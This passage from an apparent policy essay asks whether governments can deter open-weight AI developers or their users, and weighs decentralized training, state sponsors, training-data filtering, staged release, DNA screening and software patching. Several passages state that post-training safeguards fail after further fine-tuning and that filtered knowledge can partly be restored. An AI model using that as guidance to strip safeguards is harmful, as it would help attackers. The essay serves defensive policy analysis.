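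Someone also has to make decisions like those of Covenant-72B's organizers. Contributors could vote on them, but they might disagree or split into rival runs, each with less computing power. A network would also need enough people with suitable hardware. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak it used about 280,000 graphics cards, and it became the first computing network to pass 10^18 calculations per second. At that speed and perfect efficiency, it would need about 440 days to match the calculations Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training involves very different work, so a real run would probably take much longer.

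Like a terrorist network, an unfinished training run would still depend on people who keep working for it. Contributors have to pay for electricity until training ends, so a state might stop a leaderless run by deterring enough of them. The state would lose that chance once they finished training and published the weights.

When a training run has no leaders, a government has no one to bargain with. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front's leaders could promise to give up their foreign allies, and the Philippine government could hold them to it. Nobody could promise that a leaderless run would exclude data about viruses. A government could offer each contributor immunity for leaving, but it couldn't offer the network anything in return for a safer model. It would have to write a law that applied to everyone who took part and hope that enough of them obeyed.

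### When a government is the sponsor

Davis and Jenkins thought the United States might also deter al-Qaida's state supporters, since a government is easy to locate and has territory and an economy to lose. Some open AI developers also have state support, so threatening their sponsors might seem like a natural strategy.

International rules forbid governments to shelter terrorists, but no such rule covers support for open AI models. Soon after September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council required every country to deny terrorists money and safe haven. A government that sheltered al-Qaida was therefore violating a rule that other countries had agreed to, and the United States could ask them to help punish it. Swiss universities, by contrast, trained the open model Apertus on a public supercomputer and published it in 2025. If another government threatened Switzerland over Apertus, most countries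 would probably take Switzerland's side.

Pressuring a state that backs such a project is therefore ordinary deterrence between states, over conduct that most states consider legitimate. The threatening government has to consider how the other could retaliate and how its own allies would react. It may also host similar projects itself. The American and British governments, for example, would have to explain why they tolerated Prime Intellect and Gensyn at home but condemned similar projects elsewhere.

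Even countries that agree about terrorism find it hard to act together. Davis and Jenkins wrote that choosing what to threaten was "the easy part", because so many measures depended on the governments of the countries where terrorists lived. European governments began cracking down soon after September 11, but Davis and Jenkins thought Saudi Arabia had much more to do, despite its long partnership with the United States. China's government has far less reason to restrain Moonshot or Alibaba at Washington's request, since its policy is to promote open AI.

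The United States does have advanced AI chips that China wants. It has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to remain useful even if decentralized training spreads. But a Chinese company faces the same restrictions whether it publishes a dangerous model's weights or withholds them, so the controls give it no reason to hold back. To turn them into deterrence, the United States would have to offer China more chips if Chinese companies kept certain models private. Chinese officials might doubt that offer, because many American officials want to slow China's AI development in any case.

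One of Davis and Jenkins's more controversial proposals might offer a better argument. They suggested that people in the Middle East would be less likely to support a biological attack on the United States if they understood that travelers would soon carry the disease back to the Middle East. A government that backs open models has the same reason to worry. If someone used a Chinese model to start a pandemic, the disease would reach China too, whoever the attacker meant to harm.

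This is persuasion, not deterrence, but it might still lead Beijing to keep virology models private out of self-interest. The argument would be less convincing for models that help people hack, because an attacker can target one country and leave the others alone.

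## Does making misuse harder work better than threatening developers?

A state can also leave developers alone and try to make their models less useful to people who want to do harm. This is deterrence by denial, which Trager and Zagorcheva thought could work against every type of terrorist group, including those that no threat of punishment would stop. The approach might therefore appeal to a government that can't find or reach the developers it worries about.

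With open models, though, stronger defenses may deter someone who would use the model in an attack, but they don't deter the developer. A bomber wants to destroy an embassy, so thicker walls can defeat his purpose, but an open developer wants people to download its model, and stronger defenses don't prevent that. If every hospital fixed the security flaws in its software, Moonshot would have just as much reason to publish its next model, and perhaps more, because critics would have less to complain about.

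### Why the theory fits attackers again

Someone who downloads a model to break into a hospital's network is much closer to the people counterterrorism theorists had in mind. He hides, and what he plans is clearly a crime. He has to prepare each attack, and he gains nothing unless it works.

If nobody can identify him, the threat of punishment may not worry him. But an attack still takes time and money. If *k* is what the attempt costs him, he goes ahead only when

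*pB* > *k* + *qC*,

where, as before, *p* is his chance of success, *B* is what success is worth to him, and *qC* is the punishment he expects. A state can lower *p* or raise *k* without knowing who he is. In this invented example, two attackers have no fear of being caught, so *qC* is zero, and better security cuts their chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1.

| | Casual attacker | Determined attacker |
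|---|---|---|
| Value of success (*B*) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cost of trying (*k*) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected benefit before (*p* = 0.4) | 20 | 400 |
| Expected benefit after (*p* = 0.1) | 5 | 100 |
| What happens | He gives up | He attacks, but usually fails |

Better security deters the casual attacker by denial, because he decides not to attack, but it is only defense against the determined attacker, who attacks anyway. But if the hospital improved its security in secret, the casual attacker would still expect a 40% chance of success and would try. A state that wants to deter people therefore has to let them know that its defenses have improved, though it needn't explain how.

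Attackers may also switch to another target. In 1998 al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because it thought they were less well protected than sites in the Middle East. Unlike some analysts, who concluded that defenses were futile, Trager and Zagorcheva think defenses help, because terrorists would probably be more motivated if they could easily strike the targets they valued most. But a target worth less to an attacker can still matter a great deal to everyone else. For example, a ransomware gang that gives up on a bank may attack a hospital instead.

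### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, developers can remove dangerous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers first had a program search every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". For their strictest model, they removed all documents containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. For a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

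The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. When the models couldn't compare the answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training on the unwanted subject, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of such training.

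Two later studies used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the effect of only about a thirtyfold cut in computing power. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

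Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data and then, at intervals during training, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much further medical training as a model that had only been filtered to catch up with an unfiltered one. That was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels.

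These models are all far smaller than the leading open ones, and none of the tests shows whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. Later modification can also weaken any safeguard built into a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering was moderately effective but not durable in models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text.

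Filtering therefore works mainly by raising *k*, the cost of trying. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable data may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 preparing fairly harmless texts and tests on biology and other subjects. A cost like that might deter someone with a passing interest, but probably not a well-funded group. Filtering counts as denial only if the attacker knows what the model lacks and can't easily get a similar unfiltered model.

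The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues don't think this would help an attacker much if the information came from a search, because he could have searched for it himself.

Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge rests on particular experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. But the company acknowledges that a capable model might work out some of what developers removed. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary skills, since someone who can find a flaw in a program to fix it can also find one to exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities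 this closely connected.

Making misuse harder can also hurt legitimate users. Glarou and Jaggi tried to suppress only medical knowledge, but in their largest model, knowledge of biology declined more than general knowledge. A filtered model might likewise be less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

Filtering also depends on developers, but they give up less by filtering a model than by not releasing it. The salaried researcher in the earlier example expected to gain 5 from a banned release, and deterring her took a chance of punishment above 2.5%. Suppose she could lawfully release a filtered version and expect to gain 4. Releasing the unfiltered model would then gain her only 1 more, so a chance of punishment above 0.5% would deter her.

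Without such a rule, the public has to rely on developers to act voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing, and most met none. The standards don't cover filtering, but a developer that hasn't tested a model properly may not know whether its filtering worked.

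### Letting defenders go first

A developer can also delay general access while defenders use the model to prepare. This is one form of staged release, the term OpenAI used in 2019 for its gradual publication of GPT-2. According to the forum post *Staged release*, the term now has no precise definition but usually means releasing a model narrowly at first and using the time to find problems.

Thinking Machines describes how an open developer might do this. Defenders would first use the model through the company's servers to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Approved defenders could then adapt it, approved researchers could examine its internal workings, and the public could use it while the company watched for misuse. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported release, and until then it could still withdraw access.

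When Thinking Machines published Inkling, it mainly argued instead that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It had four outside organizations test Inkling and also tested versions it had trained not to refuse harmful requests. Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer does so, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. Once that developer publishes a dangerous model, the others can say that theirs add no new risk.

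Companies with closed models have tried early access for defenders on a larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. OpenAI planned to expand a similar program to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026).

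Early access to closed models can also help defenders prepare for open ones. Open models are roughly four to seven months behind, according to the estimates of hacking ability described earlier. If the leading closed companies give defenders access first, defenders may have several months before an open model catches up, even if no open developer agrees to wait. The American government wouldn't need any influence over Moonshot to benefit from this. But defenders would have less time if open models caught up faster or took the lead.

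*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, models a bank and an attacker both looking for flaws in the bank's software. Early access gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack begins, and liability for harm gives it a reason to use that time. But an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software has a reason to hurry. Full liability therefore isn't always best, because the bank may spend more on extra security than it saves in losses.

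Staged release is therefore mainly a defense. It would deter attackers only if they thought defenders had already fixed too much for an attack to be worth trying. Defenders without early access may be worse off for a while if attackers already have a similar model from elsewhere. A letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026) argues against banning them, partly on the ground that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. That is a good reason to give more defenders early access, but it doesn't settle whether everyone else should get the weights at the same time.

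### Checks and repairs outside the model

Some protections work whichever model an attacker has. Someone following a model's instructions for making a virus might have to order pieces of DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare orders with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The US government has published guidance on these checks since 2010. The checks cost companies money and delay some legitimate orders, and they are much less useful if other companies don't do them too.

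Screening deters by denial when would-be attackers know about it, because it lowers their chance of getting what they need. It can also bring back the threat of punishment, because a customer who places a suspicious order has given the company a name and a delivery address. These may be false, but they still give the police a lead.

Repairing software is closer to pure defense, because a repair blocks an attack whether or not the attacker knows about it. Better models help find flaws, but people still have to check and fix many of them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged about 6,200 flaws it rated serious. By May 22, 2026, security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. By Anthropic's count, it had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

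That is only 14%, but Anthropic had reported many of the flaws recently and may have missed some repairs. It found that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers, who are often volunteers, had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says Anthropic plans to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

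Fixing some of a program's flaws may reduce the risk of attack by less than the share of flaws fixed, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of finding and exploiting each.

| Flaws left | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 5 | 10% |

Fixing 60 of the 100 flaws still leaves the attacker more likely than not to succeed, and his chances may be even higher if the people who run the program don't install the fixes. In practice, defenders can reduce the damage by fixing the worst flaws first and adding other layers of protection, so that a single flaw doesn't give an attacker everything.

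### Who pays, and what no one can defend

Suppose a new open model makes hacking easier, and 5,000 hospitals each spend $40,000 on extra security because of it. That is $200 million in total, none of it paid by the developer. Many of the hospitals may never have used the model. A government could tax developers to cover these costs, but it would have to find them and make them pay, which is no easier than fining them.

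Even a well-funded defense may come too late. An attacker can start using a model the day it is released, while a hospital may have to test a software fix carefully before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive. A new vaccine has to reach millions of people, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues would also restrict access to chips and model weights.

Some harms have no good defense. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. No software update can protect a child's photographs from this use, and the harm begins as soon as someone makes the image. Police can prosecute the person who made it and websites can remove copies, but only afterward. For this kind of harm, developers' decisions about what to leave out of their training data and which models not to publish matter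 much more.

### Protection without a coercible target

Resilience, society's ability to prevent attacks from succeeding and recover from those that do, doesn't depend on finding an AI developer who can be coerced. A hospital with secure software is safer whether the attacker's model came from a company in Beijing, an anonymous uploader, a leak, or a training run that nobody controlled, and it is also safer from attackers who don't use AI. Resilience can still work after people have downloaded a model and can't be made to give it up, and it doesn't discourage salaried researchers from publishing useful work.

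Making misuse harder requires many other people to cooperate, and a government may have to pay or compel them. But a DNA synthesis company or hospital is usually easier to regulate than an open developer abroad. It has a known address, often needs a license or public money, and can still act to prevent harm after a model is released. Requiring it to check orders or install software fixes also restricts publishing much less than banning model releases would.

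The best approach probably depends on the harm. For hacking, making misuse harder seems more promising than threatening developers, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders, and a repaired flaw stays repaired even if every developer later publishes its weights. Defenders will still have to repair new flaws in new software. Governments have more reason to use both approaches against pathogens, since delaying a model's release can give others time to develop vaccines and improve DNA screening.
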